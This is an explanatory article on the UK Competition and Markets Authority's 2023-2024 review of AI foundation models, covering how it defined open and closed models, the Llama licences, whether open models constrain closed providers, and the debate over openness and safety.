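# Open and closed AI models in the UK competition authority's reviews of foundation models

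## The CMA's review and what it meant by open and closed models

The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) is the United Kingdom's main competition and consumer protection regulator. Between May 2023 and April 2024 it reviewed the market for foundation models, the large AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, that developers train on vast amounts of data and that they or others can adapt to many tasks. Some developers let anyone download their models, while others keep them on their own servers and charge for access. The CMA wanted to know, among other things, whether the free models constrain the firms that charge, and it touched on whether free release makes AI less safe. The answers to both questions depend on what "open" means, and in 2023 developers and researchers were using the word in several ways.

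### How the review came about

The CMA is an independent government department with no minister at its head. It keeps markets competitive and protects consumers from unfair treatment. In March 2023 the UK government asked existing regulators, in a white paper on AI, to apply five principles: safety and security, transparency, fairness, accountability, and a way for people to contest decisions and get redress. The CMA opened its review on 4 May 2023 as part of its response. In the launch document, *AI Foundation Models* (2023), CMA chief executive Sarah Cardell and chair Marcus Bokkerink recalled the arrival of the internet and the smartphone and warned that a burst of new firms can give way to concentrated markets if nothing protects competition.

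The CMA chose three themes for its review: competition among developers of foundation models, the models' effect on competition in other markets such as search, and consumer protection. It left out matters that it thought other bodies were better placed to handle, including copyright, privacy, jobs and most of AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to behave as people intend (paragraph 12). The review therefore covered safety mainly where it overlapped with competition or consumer protection.

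The CMA published its initial report, *AI Foundation Models* (2023), on 18 September 2023, after hearing from more than 70 developers, consumer and industry bodies, academics and deployers (businesses that build a foundation model into a product or service). It published a short update paper on 11 April 2024 and a longer document, the *AI Foundation Models Technical update report* (2024), on 16 April. The CMA says on the review's case page that it is still monitoring AI markets and may publish further updates.

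The CMA gathered evidence and wrote a set of principles, which it proposed in September 2023 and confirmed in April 2024. One principle, diversity, called for a market with both open and closed models. Nothing in the review was binding on firms. The CMA also did not define a market in the legal sense. In a competition case, an authority does that by working out which products customers would treat as substitutes, so the CMA would have had to decide whether free and paid models belong in the same market. In footnote 8 of its initial report, it said that it had not defined markets this way and was using the word in its everyday sense.

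### What a developer can hand over

A trained model is mostly a very long list of numbers called weights, the multipliers that turn an input, such as a question, into an output. In pre-training, the first stage, the developer runs hundreds or thousands of gigabytes of data through the model, adjusting the weights as it goes. Fine-tuning is an optional later stage in which the developer trains the model further on a smaller, more carefully chosen data set, to improve its behaviour or to specialise it in an area such as legal documents.

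Pre-training costs far more than fine-tuning. Meta needed 2,048 specialised chips for 21 days to train the largest version of its LLaMA model, according to figures the CMA collected. The makers of Vicuna, a chatbot, fine-tuned a smaller LLaMA for about $300, which they could do because they had the weights. With only the program code and a description of the architecture, they would have had to pay for pre-training again.

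Customers without a model's weights can use the model through an API, an interface that sends their prompts to whoever hosts the model and returns the answers. They usually pay by the amount of text processed. Some providers also fine-tune a version for one customer, but they keep it on their own machines and in effect rent it out.

### Two categories, loosely drawn

The CMA divided models into two kinds at paragraph 2.20 of its initial report. Open-source models are "freely shared" and cost nothing to use, subject to a licence that may forbid commercial use. A release can include the code, architecture and training data, so that others can repeat the training, and "in some cases" the weights as well. Closed-source models are usually developed privately by a company, which decides how much to share. They include models that only the company uses, models offered through an API and, under paragraph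 2.21, models that paying customers may run on their own systems.

The CMA's description of open-source models oddly treats the weights as an occasional extra, although a business needs them if it wants to avoid pre-training. When the CMA labelled real models, it went by the weights itself. In a table of test scores, it marked Meta's Llama 2 as open and OpenAI's GPT-4 as closed, and explained in footnote 52 that it had emphasised whether the general public could get the weights. A separate count of 160 models added the label "limited" for partial access, such as through an API. It listed 68 models as open, 60 as closed and 31 as limited, and gave no label to Suno's Bark. A model behind an API is therefore closed under paragraph 2.20 but limited in the count.

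The CMA acknowledged in footnote 25 that people use "open" and "open-source" in various ways. It quoted the researchers Widder, West and Whittaker, who say the terms are often "more aspiration or marketing than technical descriptor". In footnote 24 it started from the term's meaning in software, where open source means code that anyone can inspect, modify and enhance. It set aside other principles that many programmers attach to the term, such as unrestricted licensing.

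A model is "open-weight" if anyone can download its weights, whether or not its developer publishes the code and training data. The term is more exact than "open-source", which the CMA used for many models whose developers had released only the weights.

### What the Llama licences allowed

Meta's *Introducing LLaMA* (2023) announced the first Llama model on 24 February 2023. The licence allowed only non-commercial research, and Meta decided case by case who could have the model, so no business could lawfully put it into a product. The CMA still called it open-source at paragraph 3.34 of the initial report.

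Llama 2 followed in July 2023, free of charge and with commercial use allowed. Under Meta's *Llama 2 Community License Agreement*, however, any firm whose products had more than 700 million monthly users in June 2023, the calendar month before release, had no rights to the model until Meta granted it a separate licence, which Meta could refuse at its sole discretion. Firms that passed the threshold later kept their rights. In practice the clause excluded almost only a handful of the largest technology companies. The CMA's summary, in footnote 184, gives the threshold without the date. Meta kept the clause for Llama 3.2 but applied the test at that version's release date, so a firm that had grown past the threshold since Llama 2 could need a separate licence.

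Another clause forbids using Llama 2 or its output to improve a different large language model. This would not affect most deployers, but it would prevent a developer from training a rival model on Llama's output. Fortune (2023) reported these terms alongside the announcement by Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, that "open source drives innovation". The licence itself describes the model as Meta's "proprietary Llama 2".

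Many models had fewer restrictions. Of the 160 models the CMA counted, 35 used the Apache 2.0 licence and 13 used the MIT licence, both of which permit commercial use. But the CMA cautioned at paragraph 2.36 that a business wanting one of the best-performing models on such terms might have few options. At paragraph 3.105 it asked who would control access to open models in future, and what limits they would set.

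### From two boxes to a spectrum

In paragraph 3.25 of its 2024 report, the CMA recorded that stakeholders wanted policymakers to see open and closed as the ends of a spectrum rather than as a binary. It reprinted a diagram by Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly released models. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) used releases from 2018 to 2022 to distinguish six levels of access.

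| Level | What outsiders get | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | No access to the model, though perhaps an announcement or a product that uses it | DeepMind's Gopher |
| Gradual or staged | Access in steps over a set period, while the developer studies the risks | OpenAI's GPT-2, in four sizes over nine months |
| Hosted | Use through the developer's own website or app | Midjourney's image generator |
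| Cloud-based or API | Requests sent from the customer's own software, sometimes with fine-tuning | OpenAI's GPT-3 |
| Downloadable | The model itself, but not every component behind it, such as the training data | Meta's OPT-175B |
| Fully open | Every component, including training data and code | EleutherAI's GPT-J |

Gating is a separate choice in this scheme. A developer can offer hosted, API or downloadable access to everybody or only to people it approves. Gating works better on an API, where the developer can monitor users and cut them off, than on a download, which an approved user can pass on to others. The first LLaMA would count as downloadable and gated. Llama 2 was gated much less strictly, but it is still a level below fully open because Meta did not release the training data. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) says that people generally use "open-source"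 to mean both fully open models and downloadable models without a gate, which is close to how the CMA used the term.

*Openness in AI and downstream governance* (2025) still uses the gradient to describe how firms' release strategies differ. The CMA adopted it only partly. At paragraph 2.5 of the 2024 report, it described a spectrum from closed models (proprietary, commercial or internal) to open-source ones (non-commercial, with weights and training recipes available). This mixes up how much a developer shares with whether anyone makes money from it, and Llama 2, which businesses could download and use commercially, fits neither end. The CMA then went back to two categories when it counted models. Of more than 120 released since September 2023, it called 52 open-source and 21 closed or limited, which leaves over 40 in neither category.

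### A stricter definition

The Open Source Initiative, best known for its definition of open-source software, began working on an equivalent for AI while the CMA was writing its first report. The Open Source Initiative (2024) released version 1.0 on 28 October 2024, six months after the CMA's last document in the review. Under this definition, an AI system is open source only if people are free to use it for any purpose without asking permission, study it, modify it and share it. To make those freedoms usable, the definition also requires the weights, the complete code for training and running the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. The same conditions apply to weights on their own, so publishing weights alone does not make them "open source weights".

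The Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0* does not require developers to publish all their training data. They must share what the law lets them share and describe the rest in detail. Some critics thought this too lenient and wanted every data set published. The organisation replied in its FAQ that such a rule would confine open-source AI to a tiny niche and keep it out of fields like medicine, where developers often cannot lawfully pass on patient data.

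Even so, few well-known models meet the definition. The CMA had listed prominent open-source models at paragraph 2.15 of its 2024 report, and volunteers for the Open Source Initiative checked several of them. OLMo, from the research institute AI2, passed. Mistral's Mixtral, Microsoft's Phi-2 and Meta's Llama 2 failed because they lacked required components, had incompatible licences, or both. BLOOM, which Solaiman had given as an example of a fully open model, would probably have needed a different licence to pass. SiliconANGLE's *OSI clarifies what makes AI systems open-source* (2024) reported that Meta immediately rejected the definition.

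The stricter test is probably wrong for a competition authority. A deployer deciding whether to drop a paid API needs weights it can run and permission to use them commercially, but it can usually manage without the training data. A definition that excludes Llama 2 and Mixtral would therefore leave out models that deployers could have switched to. The CMA's 2023 definition, however, is too broad, because it includes models that no business may use. "Open-weight, with a licence for commercial use" would have suited the competition question better than either definition, though it would still not cover terms such as Meta's 700 million threshold. The CMA did not adopt this wording, and by 2025 it was using the term "open-access" models.

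### Why give a model away?

Pre-training is expensive. The CMA cited estimates of about $1.3 million in computing costs for GPT-3 and about $10 million for Google's PaLM. A firm that publishes its model's weights lets rivals use the result. Some developers have no commercial aim. For the others, the CMA suggested two motives for publishing at paragraph 2.23.

One reason to give a model away is to draw in developers. The more people work with a model, the more improvements they find, and the firm can use them in the products it charges for. The other reason is to sell something that goes with the model. When one product becomes cheaper, people buy more of whatever they need alongside it. A free model still needs computing power to run, and the biggest are too large for ordinary consumer hardware, so a cloud company can give the model away and bill for the machines. Other firms sell consultancy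 or support. A social network can also gain if cheap AI-made content keeps its users engaged.

Meta fits this account well. In 2024 remarks quoted by Fortune (2025), Zuckerberg argued that releasing Llama "doesn't undercut our revenue" the way it would for closed providers, because Meta does not depend on selling access to models. For a company that does, open release lets competitors copy and adapt its product. Nvidia, the main supplier of AI chips, also releases open models, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, supports open weights, according to NBC Palm Springs (2026). If more people use more models, demand for chips should rise.

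These motives may not last. Once developers depend on a model, its owner may earn more by restricting it. The US Federal Trade Commission called this tactic "open first, closed later" in a 2023 blog post, which the CMA cited at paragraph 3.107. A firm may also change its mind about which approach is more profitable. In late 2025, Meta shifted its effort to a closed model, Spark, to compete with OpenAI and Anthropic, according to NBC Palm Springs. In August 2026, Meta announced plans to release the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, which Fortune (2026) described as the company's most advanced model on the market.

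## How the CMA judged open models as competitors, 2023 to 2024

Competition authorities call a rival product a competitive constraint when enough customers would switch to it if their supplier raised prices or cut quality, even if the rival is not as good. In September 2023 the best models were closed, so the CMA had to judge whether open models that performed worse could still constrain the firms that owned the closed ones.

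The CMA came close to a workable definition of "open-source" for judging competition in footnote 5 of the short version of its September report. It emphasised generally available weights and a fairly permissive licence, including for commercial use, because it said these matter most to competition. But it did not keep to this, and some of its main evidence came from models that no business could lawfully use.

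### Why a weaker model might be good enough

An open model lets a newcomer skip pre-training and its cost. The CMA cited estimated computing costs of $4 million for Meta's LLaMA and $100 million for the much larger Megatron-Turing NLG (paragraph 1.31 of the short version). Boston Consulting Group, quoted in footnote 191 of the full report, put the cost of creating a new cutting-edge model at $50 million to $90 million or more. The CMA thought this saving could make it hard for early movers to keep their lead (paragraph 3.94).

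Some stakeholders told the CMA that open pre-trained models were generally smaller and weaker than the best closed ones, perhaps because closed developers had more data and better hardware (paragraph 3.53). But developers had found cheap ways to narrow the gap by fine-tuning open models. One method, low-rank adaptation, leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a much smaller set of extra numbers, so a team can try many versions for little money. Anyone can also copy an open model and change the copy without affecting the original, so many teams can work on the same model at once.

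Many tasks do not need the best model. At paragraph 3.84 the CMA gave the examples of sorting customer reviews and writing product descriptions. It also said that a specialised model might beat a cutting-edge one at its own task, and gave the example of Einstein GPT, which Salesforce offers for managing customer relationships. Einstein GPT is a commercial product, so this example does not show that open models can compete.

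From these steps the CMA concluded that open models might constrain closed ones even if they never reached the frontier (paragraph 3.87). But if customers came to want the best model for most purposes, one or a few firms at the frontier might dominate (paragraph 3.88). Improvements in general-purpose models could have a similar effect, because a specialised rival would then have to be closer to the frontier to win customers (paragraph 3.89).

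### A worked example

The figures in this example are illustrative and not from the CMA. A retailer uses a model to sort and answer customer emails. The model processes a billion tokens (words or parts of words) a month, and the retailer pays a closed provider £10 per million tokens to use it through an API. The retailer could instead rent machines and run an open model, but its staff would have more mistakes to correct.

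| Monthly cost | Closed API | Self-hosted open model |
|---|---|---|
| API charges | £10,000 | none |
| Rented machines | none | £4,000 |
| Engineers' time | none | £2,000 |
| Correcting the extra mistakes | none | £1,000 |
| Fine-tuning and moving (£12,000, spread over a year) | none | £1,000 |
| Total | £10,000 | £8,000 |

The retailer would save £2,000 a month by switching to the open model, so the provider has to cut its API price to about £8 per million tokens to keep the retailer. As long as the provider believes the retailer would switch, the open option caps the API's price at that level, even though the open model is worse and the retailer may never install it.

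The cap depends heavily on volume. In the example, the retailer has fixed costs of £7,000 a month, and corrections add £1 per million tokens. For a firm that processes V million tokens a month, the cap in pounds per million tokens is 7,000/V + 1. A smaller retailer with 100 million tokens a month would face a self-hosting cost of £71 per million, so the provider could charge it £10 per million with little risk of losing it to self-hosting. A cloud company can help small customers by hosting the open model itself and billing by the token, which spreads the fixed costs over many users.

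The retailer's choice also depends on the open model's quality. If its extra mistakes cost £4,000 a month instead of £1,000, self-hosting would cost £11,000 and the retailer would stay with the API at £10.

The £12,000 for fine-tuning and moving is on the low side. Boston Consulting Group, which the CMA cited in footnote 197, estimated that adapting an existing model to a related task costs $10,000 to $100,000, or $1 million to $10 million or more if the work involves complex proprietary data. Still, the decision in the example is realistic. The CMA noted in its 2024 report (paragraph 3.26) that businesses may experiment with a closed model and then move to an open one for the finished product. They might do so to save money, stay flexible and avoid depending on a developer that could withdraw the model.

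### Vicuna and the leaked Google memo

The CMA's evidence on quality included Vicuna-13B, which the research organisation LMSYS made by fine-tuning Meta's LLaMA on conversations that people had shared from ChatGPT. LMSYS did this within three weeks of LLaMA leaking online in March 2023. At paragraph 3.55 of the full report, the CMA repeated the claim that Vicuna delivered 90% of ChatGPT's quality, without explaining how LMSYS had measured it. In Box 1 of the short version, the CMA explained that LMSYS had used OpenAI's GPT-4 as the judge, in what LMSYS called "a fun and non-scientific evaluation".

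A score of this kind is weak evidence of whether customers would switch. A model trained on ChatGPT conversations may learn to sound like ChatGPT without being right as often, and an AI judge may reward the style. Businesses also could not lawfully have replaced ChatGPT with Vicuna, because LLaMA's licence allowed only research use. The same was true of Alpaca, another LLaMA-based model, which a university team built for $600. The CMA acknowledged the licence problem for Alpaca in footnote 21 of the short version and replied that firms could do similar work with Llama 2 or Falcon-40B, which allowed commercial use. That is a fair reply on cost, but it does not supply the missing evidence on quality.

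The CMA also cited a leaked memo by a Google engineer, which the research firm SemiAnalysis published in 2023 as "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI" (a moat is an advantage that keeps rivals out). In the CMA's summary, the engineer argued that open models constrained closed ones because they were cheaper, easier to customise and subject to fewer restrictions (footnote 179). The CMA cited the memo alongside a similar argument from an unnamed market participant, who said that some providers of open models could compete without the benefits of scale or user feedback (paragraph 3.100). The memo is interesting because the engineer worked for a company with something to lose from open models, but it is one employee's opinion and doesn't show that Google had lost customers or changed its prices.

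Benchmarks were not much stronger as evidence. Rankings on Hugging Face showed open models improving, but the CMA warned at paragraph 3.56 that the metrics were "highly subjective" and that developers tend to choose those that favour their own models. It cited the same leaked memo for its criticism of the metrics.

### Why the supply might dry up

The CMA was unsure who would keep paying to pre-train the open models that others build on. Open developers might struggle to raise money unless they could sell something alongside the model, such as software that makes it easier to use (paragraph 3.103). One prominent contributor, which the CMA did not name, had indicated that it would stop developing foundation models after releasing several small ones (paragraph 3.104). On the other hand, Meta had just opened Llama 2 to most businesses, and OpenAI had announced plans for an open model (paragraph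 3.106).

Licences could also limit competition, as LLaMA's had, and so could closed providers' terms. The CMA noted at paragraph 3.105 that OpenAI's terms might prohibit customers from using its models to develop competing ones. This restriction deserved more than the CMA's brief mention, because Vicuna's makers had relied on ChatGPT's answers. A closed provider that can enforce such a term can block one of the cheapest ways of catching up with it.

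Developers might also use the "open first, closed later" tactic. In footnote 186, the CMA quoted the Federal Trade Commission's warning that firms can use open source to attract business, collect data and gain scale, then close off their systems to lock in customers and exclude competitors.

The tactic works less well with downloaded weights than with an online service. A developer cannot take back copies that people already have, and a firm that runs a model on its own machines does not have to send any data back. But those copies become outdated, so the developer can gradually remove the constraint by no longer publishing new models' weights. In the worked example, if the developer keeps its next model closed while the API keeps improving, the old open model's mistakes become more costly relative to the API's. Once that difference exceeds £3,000 a month, the retailer no longer has a reason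 to leave at £10.

### What the April 2024 report added

Developers were still releasing open models in spring 2024. The CMA listed several prominent ones at paragraph 2.15 of its 2024 report, including Mistral's Mixtral 8x7B, Google's Gemma and Databricks' DBRX. Reports claimed that Mixtral rivalled GPT-3.5, an earlier OpenAI model. Abacus.AI claimed that Smaug-72B, which it had made by fine-tuning an open model from Alibaba, outperformed GPT-3.5. GPT-4 was still widely regarded as a leading model. If the claims were right, open models were behind the frontier but good enough for many tasks, as the 2023 argument describes.

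The CMA counted 52 open models and 21 closed or limited ones among more than 120 new models, using a public database at Stanford University (paragraph 2.5). It did not account for the rest, which may have had no access label in the database.

The missing labels make the figures hard to use. Among labelled models, 71% were open. Across all models, the open share could be anywhere from about 43%, if all the unlabelled ones were closed, to over 80%, if they were all open.

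Even a complete count would measure releases, not use. A fine-tuned variant that nobody runs counts as much as GPT-4. The 52 open releases also do not necessarily represent 52 independent suppliers, because developers often build one open model on another. Usage figures would be better, but they could also miss competitive pressure from open models, since the threat of switching can hold down prices even if nobody switches. The most direct evidence would be closed providers cutting prices or improving quality because customers had an open alternative, but the CMA did not present any. Most stakeholders told the CMA that they had not switched providers (paragraph 3.44), and it said that the extent to which businesses were deploying smaller or specialised models was "currently unclear" (paragraph 3.30).

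The report included new examples of developers changing their terms. Mistral, a French start-up, released its first models openly in 2023, but in 2024 it released its newest ones, Large, Medium and Small, under paid commercial licences (paragraph 3.28). Stability AI had introduced a membership scheme that priced commercial use by customer size (paragraph 3.35). Neither case proves that the firm had planned from the start to attract users and then charge them. Both developers needed revenue, and the CMA accepted that firms should profit from developing the best models (paragraph 3.37).

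The CMA was more worried about who could afford to make open models. One stakeholder said that open-source development depended on continued support from large technology companies. The CMA largely agreed at paragraph 3.29, observing that well-funded firms had developed many of the most capable open models. Meta and Google are obvious examples. Mistral was small, but it had raised $113 million within four weeks of its founding. Some open models had public backing instead, such as Falcon, which came from a state-funded institute in the United Arab Emirates.

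### The Diversity principle and the three risks

The CMA proposed seven principles in 2023. One was Diversity, which it summarised as "sustained diversity of business models, including both open and closed". It explained that open-source models can help to "reduce barriers to entry and expansion".

In April 2024 the CMA merged two of the principles, Choice and Flexibility, which left six:

- Access: developers can get the data, computing power, expertise and money they need.
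- Diversity: the market sustains a range of models and model types.
- Choice: customers can decide how to use models and can switch between them.
- Fair dealing: firms do not use anti-competitive tactics such as bundling.
- Transparency: customers get the information they need about a model's risks and limits.
- Accountability: developers and deployers take responsibility for what they control.

Silicon UK's *UK Regulator Flags Competition Risks Of AI Foundation Models* gives the new headline for the Diversity principle as "sustained diversity of models and model types". The headline no longer mentioned open and closed models, but the full text still covered both, for general and specialised needs, according to the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *The CMA's plans to mitigate a "winner takes all dynamic"* (2024).

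In paragraph 3.42, the CMA said it wanted to cover the widest range of diversity, in addition to the "crucial role" of open models. This broader wording suits its argument about smaller and specialised models, some of which are closed. It also makes clearer that the CMA valued openness as a means of preserving choice. In paragraph 4.7, it said it would be concerned if the market failed to sustain a range of models, including open ones, "if that resulted in less choice".

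The CMA's overall view had become gloomier in the meantime, even though open models were doing well. Announcing the update, chief executive Sarah Cardell told the CMA's audience in Washington that it had begun the work curious and now had "real concerns". The CMA's *AI Foundation Models Update paper* (2024) set out three risks at paragraph 29:

1. Firms that control critical inputs, such as computing power, may restrict access to them to shield themselves from competition.
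2. Powerful firms may use their position in existing markets, such as search or office software, to distort customers' choice of AI services.
3. Partnerships involving the leading firms may reinforce or extend their market power.

Open models only partly reduce each of these risks. A deployer that downloads a model avoids the cost of pre-training, but it still needs machines to run the model. If the retailer's monthly bill for machines rose from £4,000 to £6,000, self-hosting would cost as much as the API. A cloud company that also sells a closed model, or has invested in one, might welcome that. The second risk concerns distribution. Microsoft was building its Copilot assistant into Office and Windows, and being free does not give a rival the same access to users.

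The CMA had found more than 90 partnerships involving Google, Apple, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon or Nvidia (paragraph 43). It accepted that partnerships can help independent developers to survive, but feared that large firms could use them to neutralise a future rival or steer the market away from a range of business models. Around the time Mistral moved its newest models to paid licences, it also announced a partnership with Microsoft, which offered Mistral Large on its Azure cloud service. The timing does not show that Microsoft caused the change, but the partnership shows how an open developer can come to rely on one of the firms it might otherwise constrain.

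### Can openness strengthen large firms?

Widder, West and Whittaker made the more basic criticism in *Open (For Business)* (2023) that publishing a model does not give outsiders the computing power, data and skilled labour to build one from scratch or run it at scale, all of which a few companies still control. Those companies can also gain from openness. Outsiders improve their technology for free, and developers who learn on Meta's PyTorch or Google's TensorFlow, two free toolkits for building AI, produce work that fits easily into the companies' own systems. On this view, openness alone will not create meaningful competition and may entrench the firms that practise it.

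The CMA accepted much of this. In 2023 it cited the three researchers and the Federal Trade Commission on the danger of firms closing their models later. In 2024 it acknowledged that open models depend on well-funded firms, and warned that online marketplaces for models, such as Amazon's Bedrock, could become a way to control distribution (paragraph 3.36). Bedrock offers both open and closed models, so a customer who switches between them may still be paying Amazon.

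The CMA did not treat openness itself as a possible source of market power. At paragraph 3.38 it listed TensorFlow and PyTorch among the benefits of the open-source ecosystem, without asking what Google and Meta gained from them. In the update paper, it called open models "an important force for competition and innovation" (paragraph 13) and did not mention them in its discussion of the three risks.

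The two positions can be reconciled, because Llama could hold down OpenAI's prices and strengthen Meta at the same time. The retailer in the example would pay less whatever Meta's motives were. The CMA wanted competition "between the largest incumbents" (paragraph 7) as well as from independent developers, so competitive pressure from Meta was still useful. The researchers' criticism is stronger over a longer period, because the retailer's bargaining position then depends on Meta's decision about the next model.

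## How the CMA weighed safety against openness, and how others responded

Free models can hold down the prices of closed ones, but fraudsters can download them too. The CMA raised this problem in September 2023 and again in April 2024, but it never decided how much safety, if any, was worth giving up for more competition. It said in paragraph 6.45 of its initial report that assessing in detail how its own aims interact with others, such as AI safety, was beyond the scope of the review.

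### The CMA's concerns in 2023

The CMA listed four safety concerns about foundation models in general: misuse, such as fraud; false or misleading information; bias against groups of people; and misalignment with designers' intentions or human values (paragraph 6.46). It said that open models might add to some of these problems because bad actors can get them more easily, for example to make scams more convincing, and because it is hard to keep quality control and safety measures consistent (paragraph 6.47).

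Many people with varying expertise contribute to open models, so no single organisation can make them all follow the same policies or track who is using the model for harm, whereas a closed model has one owner who controls it (paragraphs 3.52 and 3.108). But people who can inspect a model can better judge its reliability and fix its faults (paragraph 3.50).

The CMA offered little evidence that openness makes misuse worse. Its source for the misuse warning in paragraph 3.108 was a Europol report on ChatGPT, a closed model.

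The CMA also warned that competition might not lead firms to invest enough in safety, in which case regulation might be needed (paragraph 6.47). It didn't explain why, but the usual economic reason is that many of the people harmed are not customers. A retailer will pay more for a model that makes fewer mistakes with its orders, but it has much less reason to pay for one that refuses to help fraudsters, because the victims are mostly strangers. Consistent with this explanation, stakeholders later told the CMA that clients and investors pressed developers to be open about performance and accuracy, but that there was less pressure to be open about weaknesses (footnote 226 of the 2024 report).

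In 2024 the CMA also said that healthy competition can have the opposite effect, encouraging firms to improve safety, accuracy and reliability (paragraph 4.9). Both effects are plausible. Competition should help with faults that customers notice, but do much less to reduce harm to other people.

Regulation could fill that gap, but it can also reduce competition. At paragraph 6.50 of the initial report, the CMA said overly burdensome rules could lead to concentration and become a barrier to entry. Suppose every developer had to spend £2 million on testing before releasing a model (an illustrative figure, not the CMA's). A firm that earns £1 billion a year from its model would spend 0.2% of that revenue on testing, while a start-up that earns £4 million would spend half. A developer that gives its model away would have no sales to pay for the tests.

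### Both sides' evidence in 2024

One developer told the CMA that developers of closed models can build in safeguards at several layers and monitor for harm (paragraph 3.85 of the 2024 report). With an open model, bad actors can more easily remove the safeguards or fine-tune the model for harmful purposes, and nobody else can monitor a copy they run on their own hardware.

Another stakeholder accepted that developers of open models cannot monitor use directly. But it argued that publishing documentation exposes a model to outside scrutiny, and that users' reports of bad output improve later versions (paragraph 3.86). The CMA also cited EleutherAI, a non-profit research group that releases open models. EleutherAI argued that outsiders cannot verify many claims about a model without its weights (paragraph 3.70).

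These arguments mostly concern different problems. Scrutiny helps honest users find faults they want fixed, but a fraudster can ignore the fix and keep using the old version. Monitoring can catch the fraudster, but it does not help a business check a developer's claims about a model.

The CMA said that all foundation models need effective technical and policy mitigations, and that governance should not place a "disproportionate burden" on open models (paragraph 3.39). It also warned that new rules could chill competition if only larger firms could comply with them (paragraph 4.8).

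This does not settle what burden would be proportionate. Any developer can test a model before release or document its training data. An API provider could also meet a duty to monitor users or withdraw a dangerous model, but a developer whose weights are already public could not. The CMA did not say whether it believed this made open models more dangerous. If it does, stricter rules for them would be proportionate, but if not, such a duty would remove competitors for little benefit.

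### Who can put a mistake right?

The CMA illustrated accountability with three supply chains (Figures 27 to 29). They resemble examples that Ian Brown set out in a 2023 paper for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation that studies data and AI. In an integrated chain, one firm develops the model and builds it into its own product. In an API chain, the developer keeps the model and a deployer builds on it. In an open-source chain, the developer publishes the model and the deployer takes responsibility for any changes it makes.

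The table applies these chains to an invented case, in which a shop's AI assistant wrongly tells customers that they cannot return faulty goods.

| | Integrated | API | Open-source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preventing the mistake | One firm can test the model and the product together | The developer tests the model; the shop tests the assistant but depends on the developer for information about pre-training | The developer tests and documents the model; the shop tests its own version |
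| Noticing it | The firm sees both the complaints and how the model is behaving | The shop sees the complaints; the developer may be able to monitor requests | The shop sees the complaints; the developer learns of them only if someone reports them |
| Correcting it | The firm changes the model or the product | The developer can change the model for all its customers; the shop can add checks or stop using it | The shop can fine-tune or replace its copy; the developer can publish a new version but cannot make anyone install it |

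A shop with technical staff may be better off with the open model, because it can correct the fault without waiting for the developer. A shop without them would probably prefer the API. Both need to know how the developer trained the model. The CMA said that deployers who lack this information cannot know the true scope of the risk (paragraph 3.79). It also reminded firms throughout the chain that they already have obligations under consumer law (paragraph 3.94).

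The Ada Lovelace Institute argued that regulators should require firms to pass on critical information and provide redress, and suggested that independent organisations could audit or certify AI components (paragraph 3.84). The CMA reported these proposals but only urged firms to act responsibly.

All three chains also assume that the deployer wants to correct the mistake. If the deployer is a fraudster, an API provider can still close the account, but nobody in the open-source chain can stop him from using his copy. The CMA did say that developers and deployers should allow for misconduct by end users when they design their systems (paragraph 3.91), which the developer of an open model has to do before release.

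### Meta's study and other replies to the CMA

Open Loop, a Meta programme that gathers feedback on technology policy, published a study of the CMA's principles in February 2025. Meta designed the UK programme and carried it out with the consultancy Accenture. They surveyed and interviewed 14 UK organisations that were using foundation models, including start-ups, large companies and public bodies. They also held three meetings with a group of experts and a workshop that CMA and government officials attended. The experts included Amanda Brock of OpenUK, which represents the UK's open technology sector, and Elizabeth Seger of the think tank Demos, who led the writing of *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*.

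Participants rated statements about open and closed models on a scale from 1 to 5. These are the average scores:

| Statement about the models | Open | Closed |
|---|---|---|
| They help with transparency and accountability | 4.4 | 3.2 |
| They are easy to develop with | 4.1 | 3.6 |
| There is a diverse range of them | 4.0 | 3.5 |
| They are good for security and data privacy | 4.3 | 4.2 |
| They are challenging to staff and integrate | 3.2 | 2.9 |

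Participants also liked being able to keep sensitive data on their own systems. But they were unsure who would be responsible if an open model caused harm, and Open Loop found that this uncertainty had slowed the uptake of open models in particular. Even honest firms face this drawback of the open-source chain, because a deployer that gains more control may also take on more of the blame.

The scores are weak evidence about open models in general. With 14 respondents, a gap of 0.1 amounts to one or two of them choosing a score one point higher, so the result on security and privacy is effectively a tie. The gap on transparency is much larger, but only one organisation (7% of respondents) reported any experience with fully open models. The survey counted downloadable models separately, so others may have used models like Llama, but some of the scores probably reflect reputation more than experience.

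Meta also had an interest in the result, since it publishes the Llama models. Open Loop recommended that the CMA encourage businesses to adopt open models, and that future legislation support them. The CMA's Diversity principle, by contrast, does not favour one kind of model. Open Loop's request for clearer responsibilities is easier to accept, since it would help deployers whichever model they chose. None of Open Loop's recommendations dealt with criminals misusing downloaded models.

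Participants also wanted more clarity on how competition law and data protection law interact. The CMA and the Information Commissioner's Office (the data protection regulator) described their work on foundation models in a joint 2025 article, the DRCF's *Harnessing Innovation and Growth Opportunities from AI Foundation Models*.

Others responded to the CMA on competition. Cowen, Yakhno and Russell, in *The shaky foundations of the UK's AI response*, called the 2023 report too indecisive and too optimistic about the risk of monopoly. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin, in *Will Big Tech dominate AI*, described the apparent power of open models as probably the most striking difference from earlier technology markets.

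### The debate in Parliament

The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee was holding its own inquiry into large language models when the CMA published its first report. The committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023) records that it questioned four witnesses about open and closed models on 8 November 2023. The witnesses were contributing to the wider debate, not replying to the CMA.

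Moez Draief, managing director of Mozilla.ai, argued that open models are safer because more people can test and fix them. He did not want a few engineers in one part of the world to define safety. He also warned that if testing became too onerous, only a few firms could afford to pass. The CMA had a similar worry about regulation.

Adriano Koshiyama, who co-leads Holistic AI, gave a counterexample from facial recognition. Academics had repeatedly found bias in openly available models, he said, yet nobody had fixed the models and people were still using them. He had heard a large IT company argue that a closed supplier could instead pay a third party to test its system and accept liability if something went wrong. His example shows that after a fault is found, someone still has to correct it and users have to adopt the corrected version. It does not show that closed systems are less biased.

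John McDermid, a professor of safety-critical systems at the University of York, doubted that seeing billions of weights would tell him anything useful. He would rather know whether the training data matched the setting where people would use the model. His point weakens the argument that publishing weights makes a model transparent, although researchers who have the weights can also run and test the model.

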